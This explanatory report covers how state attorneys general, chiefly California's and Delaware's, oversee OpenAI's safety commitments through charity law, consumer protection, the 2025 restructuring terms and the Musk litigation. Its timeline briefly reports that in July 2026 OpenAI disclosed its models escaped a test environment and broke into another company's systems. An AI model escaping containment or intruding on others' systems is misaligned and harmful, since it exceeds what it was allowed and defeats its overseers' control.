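# How state attorneys general oversee AI companies' safety commitments

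## What a state attorney general can do, and what AI companies have promised

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state and can investigate companies and sue them on the public's behalf. Since 2024, several attorneys general have overseen companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), especially OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. No attorney general has a general power to regulate AI safety, so they rely on older powers over charities, business practices and public hazards, together with a few new state statutes on AI. Each of these powers lets them enforce a different kind of safety commitment. A safety commitment here means anything a developer has bound itself to or publicly said about safety, whether in a corporate charter, an agreement with a state, a published framework or an advertisement.

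A model is a program whose behavior comes from numerical parameters that a developer adjusts by processing large amounts of data. A chatbot is a product, such as ChatGPT, in which a model replies to what a user types or says. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by operating software, with little human direction. OpenAI's documents often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI (2024) defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

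### The office

*What Attorneys General Do*, from the nonpartisan National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), describes a state attorney general as both legal counsel to the state's agencies and legislature and a representative of the public interest. Overseeing AI companies is part of the second role. According to NAAG, voters elect the attorney general in 43 states. The governor appoints one in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, the legislature chooses in Maine, and the state supreme court chooses in Tennessee.

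Attorneys general are unusually independent for state executive officials. The governor can dismiss one at will only in Alaska and Wyoming (Horton 2025, *The Use and Misuse of Consumer Protection Enforcement Authority*). An attorney general generally needs no approval from the governor or the legislature to open an investigation or file a suit, and has wide freedom to decide what the public interest requires. Horton thinks some abuse this freedom by bringing consumer cases to further their careers or hurt political opponents, and cites Ken Paxton of Texas, a Republican, and Rob Bonta of California, a Democrat who later negotiated with OpenAI. Horton also doubts that voters check them much, because in all ten states that elected an attorney general in 2024, fewer people voted in that race than for president. But the gap was only 2 to 6 percent, which is weak evidence that voters don't care.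 Still, whether a state acts on an AI company's promise depends a good deal on its attorney general's priorities.

Attorneys general often form coalitions to investigate a company, share the work and negotiate together. Each state keeps its own sovereign power, so a company that settles with 40 attorneys general signs 40 agreements, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). The largest such effort ended in 1998, when 46 states settled with the tobacco industry. The industry has paid them more than $200 billion and had to stop marketing to young people, NAAG recounts. A closer parallel to AI is the settlement that 50 attorneys general reached with the credit bureau Equifax after a 2017 data breach. Equifax paid $425 million into a fund for consumers and $175 million to the states, and it had to reorganize its data security team and monitor its systems regularly. A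 coalition can therefore get a company to change its technical practices nationwide, even though no single state could write such rules for the whole country.

Coalitions also write letters, which have no legal force of their own. But a company that receives one learns what its regulators expect and will find it harder to plead ignorance later. *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* (Weaver, Cease and Kromm, 2026) reports that 44 attorneys general backed an August 2025 letter about children's use of chatbots and social media, and 42 backed a December letter demanding safety tests and warnings from 13 technology companies.

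### The powers

Charitable supervision is the power to ensure that a nonprofit's assets serve its stated purpose. A charity exists for a broad public purpose and seldom has specific beneficiaries who could sue its managers. The ALI Adviser, a website about the work of the American Law Institute, explains that the Crown's law officers took on the job of supervising charities in England, and American attorneys general inherited it. In most states, they can sue directors who breach their duties, dissolve the organization, or agree to settlements that require new procedures and regular reports, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. They also often review the sale of a nonprofit hospital to a for-profit buyer, which is the closest familiar precedent for what OpenAI proposed in 2024.

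Every state also has a consumer protection statute that prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Many of these statutes follow a 1967 model law that grew out of joint work by the states and the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency. Depending on the state, an attorney general who wins a case can obtain an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it), civil penalties and restitution for consumers. The attorney general represents the state in these cases and, as NAAG notes, does not represent individual consumers.

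A state can sue a company for creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right of the general public, such as health or safety. The claim comes from the common law, which judges develop case by case. The state has to prove the interference and the company's responsibility for it, but not that the company broke a promise. It can then ask the court to order the company to end the interference. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes this claim against OpenAI, alongside a consumer protection claim.

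Legislatures sometimes pass a statute on a single subject and have attorneys general enforce it. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, for example, lets them sue online services over personal data collected from children under 13. California's SB 53, another such statute, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and sets penalties for failing to follow them.

Before suing under a consumer protection statute, an attorney general can issue an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony that many states call a civil investigative demand. Horton finds that attorneys general have this power in all fifty states, while the older NAAG's *State Attorneys General Powers and Responsibilities* (2021) says "most". Reasonable suspicion of a violation is enough to issue a demand, and in Texas so is a reasonable belief that an investigation would serve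 the public interest. An attorney general can also send a demand to a third party that has relevant information. Courts usually defer to the attorney general but sometimes reject a demand, as Tennessee's supreme court did in 1981 because the attorney general had not said what matter was under investigation. Horton argues that publicity about an investigation can push a company to settle long before a verdict.

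### OpenAI before the restructuring plan

OpenAI is subject to charity supervision because it began as a charity. Its founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware as a nonprofit on 8 December 2015. Under the certificate of incorporation, included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry, the corporation's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes, and no director, officer or other private person may profit from its income or assets. If the corporation dissolves, whatever remains after its debts are paid must go to another charity or to a government for a public purpose.

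Donations did not cover the cost of the research. The nonprofit raised about $137 million in cash, plus computing credits, and by 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, that could take money from investors but limited what they could earn. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

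The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter ahead of their returns. (The OpenAI Charter is a published statement of principles, separate from the certificate of incorporation, which is the legal corporate charter.) These protections were real, but they rested on private agreements that the parties could, in principle, agree to change. As the Florida Attorney General observes, no jurisdiction recognizes a capped-profit company as a distinct legal form, and OpenAI created the cap by contract.

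Microsoft invested $1 billion soon after the launch. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and by the end of 2024 more than 300 million people used it each week. By then, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the nonprofit owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit arm, and a holding company pooled the financial stakes.

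Just before the restructuring plan, the nonprofit controlled the company and had the right to all profits above the caps. Both were charitable assets, and a plan to give up either is the kind of event an attorney general reviews. After such a review, OpenAI completed a recapitalization in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit.

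### Why Delaware and California stand apart

Delaware has power over OpenAI because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of such a nonprofit. OpenAI's mission is to benefit everyone, so its beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

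California can oversee OpenAI because the state's charity supervision act covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state's agreement with OpenAI's nonprofit, applies the act to OpenAI and records that the nonprofit operates and holds charitable assets in the state. California had known of OpenAI as a charity since August 2017, when the registry received its form. The Markup (2025) reported that in December 2024 a deputy attorney general relied on the "irrevocably dedicated" clause in a letter asking how OpenAI meant to transfer assets out of the nonprofit.

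OpenAI has customers in other states but is neither incorporated nor headquartered there. Florida bases its case on the alleged millions of ChatGPT users in the state. That is enough for a consumer protection or nuisance claim, but it doesn't give Florida comparable authority to review how OpenAI's directors treat the mission. A state where a charity raises money can usually police the fundraising, but that power is much narrower. Delaware and California can go further. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told Delaware Public Media, "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit" (*Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*).

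### Four kinds of safety commitment

The most durable kind of promise is a mission in a corporate charter, but it is also the vaguest. The purpose clause of OpenAI's 2015 certificate referred to funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public, but did not mention safety. A later version, quoted in *An Open Letter* by the campaign group Not For Private Gain, gives the purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". This only implies safety, since a system that did widespread harm would hardly benefit all of humanity. To prove a breach, an attorney general would have to argue about what the mission requires in a particular case.

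The terms a company agrees to with a state can be far more specific. In its memorandum with California, OpenAI agreed that the Safety and Security Committee of its nonprofit's board can halt a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The agreement also specifies that the Superior Court in San Francisco would hear any dispute.

Developers also publish safety frameworks, documents that explain how they test for and limit severe risks from their models. OpenAI has two: the Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, and the Frontier Governance Framework, added in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026) calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. On outside testing, for example, the older framework provides for third parties to evaluate models, while the newer one says only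 that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The group opposed the restructuring and reads OpenAI's documents critically, but the comparison matters legally because the newer, narrower framework is the one OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53.

The last kind is the public or marketing statement. OpenAI's website describes safety as "core to our mission". Florida's complaint quotes this, along with messages that the state says assured parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. Florida alleges, but has not proved, that such statements deceived consumers.

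The table matches each kind of commitment with the power that applies to it most directly. It omits public nuisance claims, because they depend on harm to the public and don't require a promise, and investigative subpoenas, because they gather evidence for a later claim.

| Kind of commitment | OpenAI example | Power that reaches it | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission in a corporate charter | AGI should benefit all of humanity | Charitable supervision | Delaware and California |
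| Term agreed with a state | A board committee can halt a model's release | Charitable supervision, and a suit on the agreement itself | The state that made the agreement |
| Published safety framework | Frontier Governance Framework | A specific statute such as SB 53; consumer protection if the text misleads consumers | California under SB 53; potentially any state under consumer law |
| Public or marketing statement | Safety is "core to our mission" | Consumer protection | Any state whose consumers the statement reaches |

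### Main dates to July 2026

- **8 December 2015:** OpenAI's founders incorporate it as a Delaware nonprofit.
- **11 March 2019:** OpenAI announces its capped-profit arm.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI launches ChatGPT.
- **9 October 2024:** Delaware's attorney general opens a review of OpenAI's reported plan to restructure.
- **27 December 2024:** OpenAI publishes its plan for a public benefit corporation.
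- **May 2025:** After talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI says its nonprofit will keep control.
- **27–28 October 2025:** California signs its memorandum, Delaware announces its Statement of No Objection, and OpenAI announces its new structure.
- **December 2025:** Forty-two attorneys general write to 13 technology companies about chatbots.
- **1 June 2026:** Florida sues OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.
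- **21 July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems.

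## How California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could each investigate OpenAI's nonprofit and sue if the restructuring plan misused its assets, although OpenAI did not need a permit from either state to restructure. OpenAI therefore had to persuade both of them not to sue, and their review, which ran from October 2024 to October 2025, was largely a negotiation over what would satisfy them.

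### What each state can demand and do

California's powers come mainly from its Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. The statute, which the California Government Code's *Uniform Supervision of Trustees for Charitable Purposes Act* (2009) sets out in an earlier version, covers charitable corporations, trustees and other legal entities that hold property for charitable purposes. The California Government Code's *Section 12598* (2024) gives the attorney general primary responsibility for seeing that charities follow their articles of incorporation and for protecting their assets. (That section also mentions "public benefit corporations", but in California's nonprofit law these are charities, not PBCs like OpenAI's.)

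Section 12588 of the California Government Code allows the attorney general to investigate a charity's transactions to find out whether it is carrying out its stated purposes, even without suspecting a violation. The attorney general can require trustees, companies and other people to testify under oath and hand over documents, including evidence of assets and liabilities. The attorney general can use this evidence for a valuation, which matters whenever a charity gives something up in return for shares or money.

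Some transactions also require advance notice or approval, and the California Attorney General's *Charities* page lists separate regulations for them. Section 5913 of the state's Corporations Code, for example, requires a California charity to give 20 days' notice before it disposes of substantially all its assets. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so it could dispute whether rules written for California corporations applied to it.

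If the attorney general objects, the administrative penalties are modest. *Section 12591.1* of the California Government Code sets a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for violating the act with intent to deceive or defraud, and allows cease and desist orders. California's *Attorney General Regulations Regarding Administrative Enforcement* also allow the attorney general to suspend or revoke a charity's registration. A company of OpenAI's size would worry far more about a lawsuit for breach of charitable trust, in which a judge could block the transaction or order the company to undo it.

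The act covers out-of-state charities like OpenAI's, but how far California law governs them was open to argument. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation normally governs a corporation's dealings with its own directors and members. OpenAI relied on this doctrine in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, had its main office there, and had allegedly breached its duties there. But she ruled in January, three months after the review ended. During the review, both OpenAI and California's attorney general had a reason to avoid testing the question.

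Delaware's authority was harder to dispute because OpenAI was incorporated there. The state's attorney general can sue on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, and Title 29 of the Delaware Code lets the office subpoena witnesses and evidence. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's supreme court held that those who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. It also held that judges should not second-guess decisions that are valid on their face. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, would therefore have had to prove that OpenAI's directors had breached their duty, not merely that they had chosen badly.

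Jennings hired independent counsel and an outside financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyze the transaction's finances, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. This matters because a charity's board, which wants the deal, normally commissions its own valuation.

OpenAI's need for money gave both states leverage. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told California that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because of its unusual structure. Those who did invest had made their funding conditional on near-term structural changes. A lawsuit could therefore have hurt OpenAI by delaying the restructuring, even if the state lost.

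### The plan to end nonprofit control

Complaints about OpenAI's charitable status predate the restructuring plan. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had already urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate, and it repeated the request in *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*, citing evidence from Musk's suit. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned a conversion. In December, one of Bonta's deputies sent OpenAI a letter that only requested information, though California could have compelled an answer under section 12588 of its Government Code.

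OpenAI published its restructuring plan on 27 December 2024. The for-profit arm would have become a public benefit corporation (PBC), and the nonprofit would have given up control in exchange for a valuable equity stake in it, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025).

OpenAI presented the change as a response to competition. In its later letter to California, it pointed out that Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion on AI that year and that investors wanted ordinary shares. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already shared restructuring plans with Microsoft in February 2022. One aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control to "mitigate private benefit risk". A charity can lose its tax exemption if it serves private interests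 too much, so OpenAI saw a possible legal problem in its existing structure almost three years before it announced the change.

### The petitions and OpenAI's reply

On 9 April 2025, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofits, labor groups and foundations petitioned Bonta to act. Later that month, former OpenAI employees and others sent both attorneys general the open letter published by Not For Private Gain, asking them to keep the nonprofit in control.

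The petitioners' best argument began with the "irrevocably dedicated" clause in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, from which they inferred that the nonprofit held all its assets in a charitable trust. The nonprofit's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and its most direct means of doing so is its power over the company that might build AGI. Under the December plan, a corporate board with no accountability to the public interest would make every important decision. Giving the nonprofit shares could not make up for this loss of control, because a charity that exists to steer a technology does not fulfill its purpose by selling that control at a good price. The open letter emphasized this last point.

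The coalition wanted Bonta to stop the restructuring, obtain a proper valuation of the charitable assets, and move those assets to charities fully independent of OpenAI. As evidence of their value, it cited an offer of about $97.4 billion that Musk and other buyers made in February 2025. It also compared the case to California's actions in the 1990s on nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies.

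OpenAI replied on 15 May, ten days after it had dropped the plan to end nonprofit control. In much of its reply, it argued that the petitioners were attacking a transaction that no longer existed. The nonprofit would keep sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and could veto a change of mission or a sale. OpenAI argued that without a change of control, there was no reason to value control or to stop the deal. It also dismissed Musk's offer as a sham and said the health cases relied on a statute that covers only health facilities.

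OpenAI's defense on the charitable trust did not depend on the new plan. It argued that even if all the nonprofit's assets were in trust, they were mainly financial interests in the capped-profit company, and nobody had diverted those. It said the nonprofit had transferred other assets to the company in 2019 in exchange for a stake that an independent valuation found to be worth as much. OpenAI also denied that private gains for employees and investors made the nonprofit's tax exemption unlawful. It compared itself to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation owns the company that makes Firefox.

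The reply is convincing about the December plan, which had been abandoned, but weaker about 2019, because OpenAI relied on a valuation that its own board had commissioned. Evidence in Musk's case later showed that the nonprofit had moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property to the for-profit. Under the caps on investors' returns, profits had to exceed $250 billion before the nonprofit received its residual share. These facts don't prove the exchange was unfair, since nobody knew in 2019 whether OpenAI would earn anything, but they explain why a regulator would want its own figures.

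OpenAI's account of the new company also had a gap, because nonprofit control would not have been enough to keep the mission ahead of investors' returns. The old arrangement gave the mission that priority, but a PBC's directors have to balance the two, as the reply acknowledged. The states still had to negotiate what the directors would owe to the mission, particularly on safety.

OpenAI declined to argue about the limits of California's authority or whether California or Delaware law applied. It told Bonta that these disputes were not worth having while it was cooperating with both states' attorneys general.

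### From the revised plan to the October decisions

OpenAI and the states give similar accounts of why the plan changed in May. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, and OpenAI cites its discussions with the two offices and consultation with civic leaders. The attorneys general were probably the decisive influence, since they could have sued over the whole transaction. But OpenAI also faced petitions, protests by former employees and Musk's lawsuit, and no one can fully separate their effects from those of the attorneys general.

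Jennings spent the following months on three questions: whether the safety mission would take priority over profit, whether the nonprofit would really control the PBC, and whether the nonprofit would get a fair deal, including access to OpenAI's technology as well as money. Delaware's announcement at the end of the review doesn't state the size of the nonprofit's stake or summarize Moelis's findings, so outsiders cannot use it to judge the price.

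On 5 September 2025, the two attorneys general wrote jointly to OpenAI's board about children's safety. They cited deaths that followed extended use of chatbots, said OpenAI's safeguards had fallen short, and asked for information about its safety measures and governance. They connected these demands to the restructuring by arguing that a nonprofit whose mission is to make AI benefit humanity has to keep its products from harming people.

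The letter broadened the review to include product safety. An attorney general who wants a company to change an unsafe product usually has to allege that the company broke a law, for example by misleading consumers. Here, the attorneys general could ask whether the product's safety was consistent with a charity's purpose while OpenAI awaited their decision on its corporate structure. They did not have to prove that ChatGPT had caused a death. This approach depended on a charity controlling the company and wanting a favorable decision from the states.

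The same month, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a nonbinding agreement under which Microsoft could exchange its investments for shares in the new public benefit corporation. Bonta signed the memorandum of understanding on 27 October, and Jennings announced her Statement of No Objection the next day. Both attached safety and governance terms. Neither attorney general went to court to block the restructuring, so no judge ruled on whether either version of the plan was lawful.

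### Who else can enforce a charity's mission

If an attorney general decides not to sue, few others can. The table shows the main possibilities in California.

| Who | When they can sue |
|---|---|
| The attorney general | For any breach of a charitable trust |
| A current member, director or officer of the charity | For self-dealing by a director, if the attorney general is also a party |
| A relator (a private person suing on the state's behalf) | With the attorney general's permission |
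| Someone with a special interest in the trust | If a judge accepts that the interest is strong enough |
| Any other member of the public | Generally never; they can only petition the attorney general |

The special-interest rule dates from *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), in which several trustees of an osteopathic college sued to stop their colleagues from turning it into a conventional medical school. Before *Holt*, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's supreme court let the trustees sue, partly because an attorney general cannot watch every charity, but it did not want to expose charities to harassing lawsuits from the general public. It remained less certain whether donors could sue. They care about how a charity uses their donations and may have evidence of what it promised them, but they no longer own the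 money.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk tried several of these routes. He gave OpenAI about $38 million, left its board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. He sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024, alleging that Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had taken his donations for a charity and used them to build a business for private profit.

In November 2024, Musk named Bonta as a defendant because Bonta had not responded to a request to join as a plaintiff, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The self-dealing statute, under which Musk was also suing, required the attorney general to be a party. Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from the case, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). He argued that Musk had stated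 no valid claim against him, and he also relied on the Eleventh Amendment, which generally prevents private parties from suing a state in federal court. Bonta took no position on whether OpenAI had done anything wrong, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Jennings did not become a party but filed a friend-of-the-court brief.

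Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the self-dealing claim on 4 March 2025 because the statute requires current membership, and Musk and his co-plaintiff Shivon Zilis were only former members of OpenAI. She also refused to freeze the restructuring while the case continued. Musk had emails about OpenAI's altruistic aims but no contract or gift document, and she called it a "toss-up" whether the emails had created a charitable trust. If they had, she thought a conversion paid for with tax-deductible donations would cause the public serious and irreparable harm, and she offered a fast trial on that claim. Both attorneys general were still reviewing the December plan, so her comments may have strengthened their position even though Musk lost the motion.

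Musk and Zilis also asked Bonta to make them relators. His office refused on 14 April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The office wrote that a relator normally has no personal stake in the outcome, but that Musk appeared to want "the charitable assets for his own use", as quoted in MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). Musk's bid for OpenAI two months earlier supported that concern. In June, the office declined to reconsider, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025). The refusal concerned Musk's suitability to represent the public and was not a finding in OpenAI's favor. Bonta's own review continued.

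That left Musk's standing as a donor. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) argued that he had none, for three main reasons. First, California's courts had not adopted the newest *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential legal summary under which the person who creates a charitable trust can enforce it. Second, Musk had made his gifts for OpenAI's general purposes, which does not create a trust. Third, he had given the money through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds, whose donors can recommend where the money goes but give up legal control of it.

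Gonzalez Rogers disagreed in January 2026. She read California's cases as following the newer *Restatement*, and saw letting donors sue as a way to improve enforcement of charitable trusts. In her view, the intermediaries did not matter because they had passed on the money as Musk advised. She left for trial the question of whether he had given it on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and keep its technology open. Her reading helps large donors who want to hold a charity to its mission, but California's courts don't have to follow it, because she is a federal trial judge interpreting state law.

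The case also made public some evidence that the states' announcements had not mentioned. In November 2017, after assuring Musk that he wanted to continue with the nonprofit structure, Brockman wrote privately that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that saying they were committed would be a lie if they converted three months later. Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could read the notes as showing an intent to deceive, which was enough for a trial but did not prove Musk's claims.

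The trial ended on 18 May 2026. A nine-person jury deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Finet's *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*. He said he had learned the truth in 2022. The jurors concluded that he knew before 2021 that OpenAI had stopped operating as a nonprofit, and OpenAI's lawyers had pointed to signs as early as 2019, when it set up its capped-profit company. The cutoff for the trust claim was August 2021, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

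OpenAI won the case, but the jury never decided whether it had breached a charitable trust or misled Musk, a point his lawyer stressed afterward in the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. The verdict therefore does not vindicate OpenAI's restructuring.

Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The appeal will be difficult to win because the date he learned of the alleged breach is a question of fact, which the jury has already decided. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. xAI filed a separate appeal in July 2026, but it concerns trade secrets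 rather than OpenAI's charitable mission, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

Musk lost his lawsuit because he missed a filing deadline, but that deadline does not apply to California's attorney general. Section 12596 of the Government Code gives the office ten years to sue to enforce a charitable trust. That period would run until March 2029 if measured from the creation of the capped-profit company in March 2019.

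## The safety terms OpenAI accepted in October 2025

Bonta and Jennings each attached conditions to their decisions not to sue over OpenAI's recapitalization. California's are in its memorandum of understanding (MOU) with the OpenAI Foundation, and Delaware's are in the Statement of No Objection. The terms cover who controls the PBC, how directors make safety decisions, and what information the two states can obtain. They do not set a technical standard for how safe a model must be.

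### How the two documents compare

Most of the terms appear in both documents under different paragraph numbers, marked with ¶. The table follows a comparison by Not For Private Gain, which counts 20 concessions.

| Subject | California MOU | Delaware statement |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints PBC directors and can remove them | ¶2 | ¶1 |
| PBC shares the Foundation's mission and publishes the OpenAI Charter | ¶¶3–4 | ¶¶2–3 |
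| Foundation must approve major changes to the PBC | ¶7 | ¶5 |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | ¶8 | ¶6 |
| Safety and Security Committee: authority, chair, power to halt a release | ¶¶9–11 | ¶¶7–9 |
| Reducing risks to teenagers and others | ¶12 | ¶10 |
| Staff and resources for the Foundation | ¶13 | ¶11 |
| A second director who serves only the Foundation | ¶14 | ¶12 |
| Mostly independent PBC board | ¶15 | ¶13 |
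| Annual public report | ¶17 | ¶15 |
| Regular meetings with the state | ¶18 | ¶16 |
| 21 days' notice of listed changes, and paid experts | ¶¶19–20 | ¶¶17–18 |
| Headquarters and charitable assets in California | ¶¶1, 6 | None |

The headquarters commitment in the last row mattered to Bonta for legal as well as economic reasons, because his authority over a Delaware charity depends on its presence in California. OpenAI's commitment under ¶1 is subject to the directors' duties, so they could still move the headquarters after giving California notice.

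The documents also differ in form. The MOU is a signed agreement between Bonta's office and the Foundation, and neither can end it without the other's written consent (¶27). Because the PBC is not a party, California would probably have to enforce the PBC's obligations through the Foundation. Delaware's document is Attorney General Jennings's statement of the conditions on which she does not object. If OpenAI broke one, she would probably sue over the directors' duties to the charity rather than over a contract.

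### Control of the company

The Foundation controls the PBC through special shares called Class N. While it holds these shares, it alone can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them (¶2). The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of decision, including changing its stated mission, selling the company, and creating most new shares that carry a vote on directors (¶7). Investors therefore cannot simply outvote the Foundation and elect their own board.

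But the Foundation's board can choose to give up the Class N shares (¶2), and investors also have some power over directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the PBC's certificate of incorporation lets stockholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders other than the Foundation can remove at most a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its original 26 percent stake against a removal, holders of about 90 percent of the other shares would have to support it. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

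The PBC must also publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission (¶4). In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. Not For Private Gain agrees that it is important but points out that the promise is not in the PBC's certificate, where it would legally bind the company.

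### The rule for safety decisions

The PBC's directors usually balance profit and public benefit, but under ¶8 they may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The rule also covers all decisions by the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Because the rule is in the PBC's certificate as well as the MOU, the directors owe this duty to the company itself, and investors cannot remove the rule without the Foundation's approval.

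The rule covers less than OpenAI's old structure, which put the mission before profit in every decision. Not For Private Gain criticizes the new rule for not clearly covering lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests may also conflict with the mission. Neither state has published a definition of "safety and security issues", beyond saying that the term includes anything the committee decides it covers.

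A director can also favor a fast release for non-commercial reasons, such as a sincere belief that humanity benefits from having a powerful model sooner. The rule forbids a commercial motive but doesn't specify how much risk the mission allows.

OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the mission statement on its federal tax form, as The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* reported in February 2026. The change has drawn much criticism, but it has little effect on ¶8, because ¶3 defines the mission by the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, not the tax form. Jennings's Delaware Department of Justice also describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI.

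### The Safety and Security Committee

The SSC, a committee of the Foundation's board, has the most direct power over OpenAI's models. It oversees safety and security in their development and deployment (¶9). The PBC and the Foundation must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. OpenAI must promptly send Bonta the contract and any material amendment.

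Under ¶11, the committee can halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds permit, or require safeguards short of a halt. A company sets thresholds for dangers it has anticipated, so this power lets the committee act if testers discover a danger that no threshold covers.

The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not the PBC's (¶10). The first chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives everything the board regularly receives, plus any other information it gets about safety. These rights depend on what managers tell the board, because ¶10 gives Kolter no other way to learn of a problem they haven't reported to it.

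A committee of part-time directors also needs staff. Under ¶13, the PBC must give the Foundation the employees, services and access to models that it reasonably requires, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. No clause obliges the Foundation to demand staff, so *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, goes too far in claiming that the MOU requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly.

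The clause on teenagers is much less detailed. OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" (¶12), but the clause lists no measures and sets no standard or deadline. The word "continue" suggests that OpenAI could comply by doing what it was already doing. Seven weeks before OpenAI accepted these terms, both attorneys general had written to its board about deaths that followed chatbot use.

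### What the states get to see

The PBC must publish a report demonstrating progress toward its mission at least once a year (¶17). Its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year (¶18). OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations. Delaware has a matching term on meetings.

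The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to any of four changes (¶19):

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- a charter amendment that takes away the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its Class N rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

Delaware receives the same notice, except about the move. Either state can hire experts to review a listed change and charge the reasonable cost to the Foundation. But California's right (¶20) covers only those changes, so Bonta could not use it to bill OpenAI for hiring engineers to examine a model.

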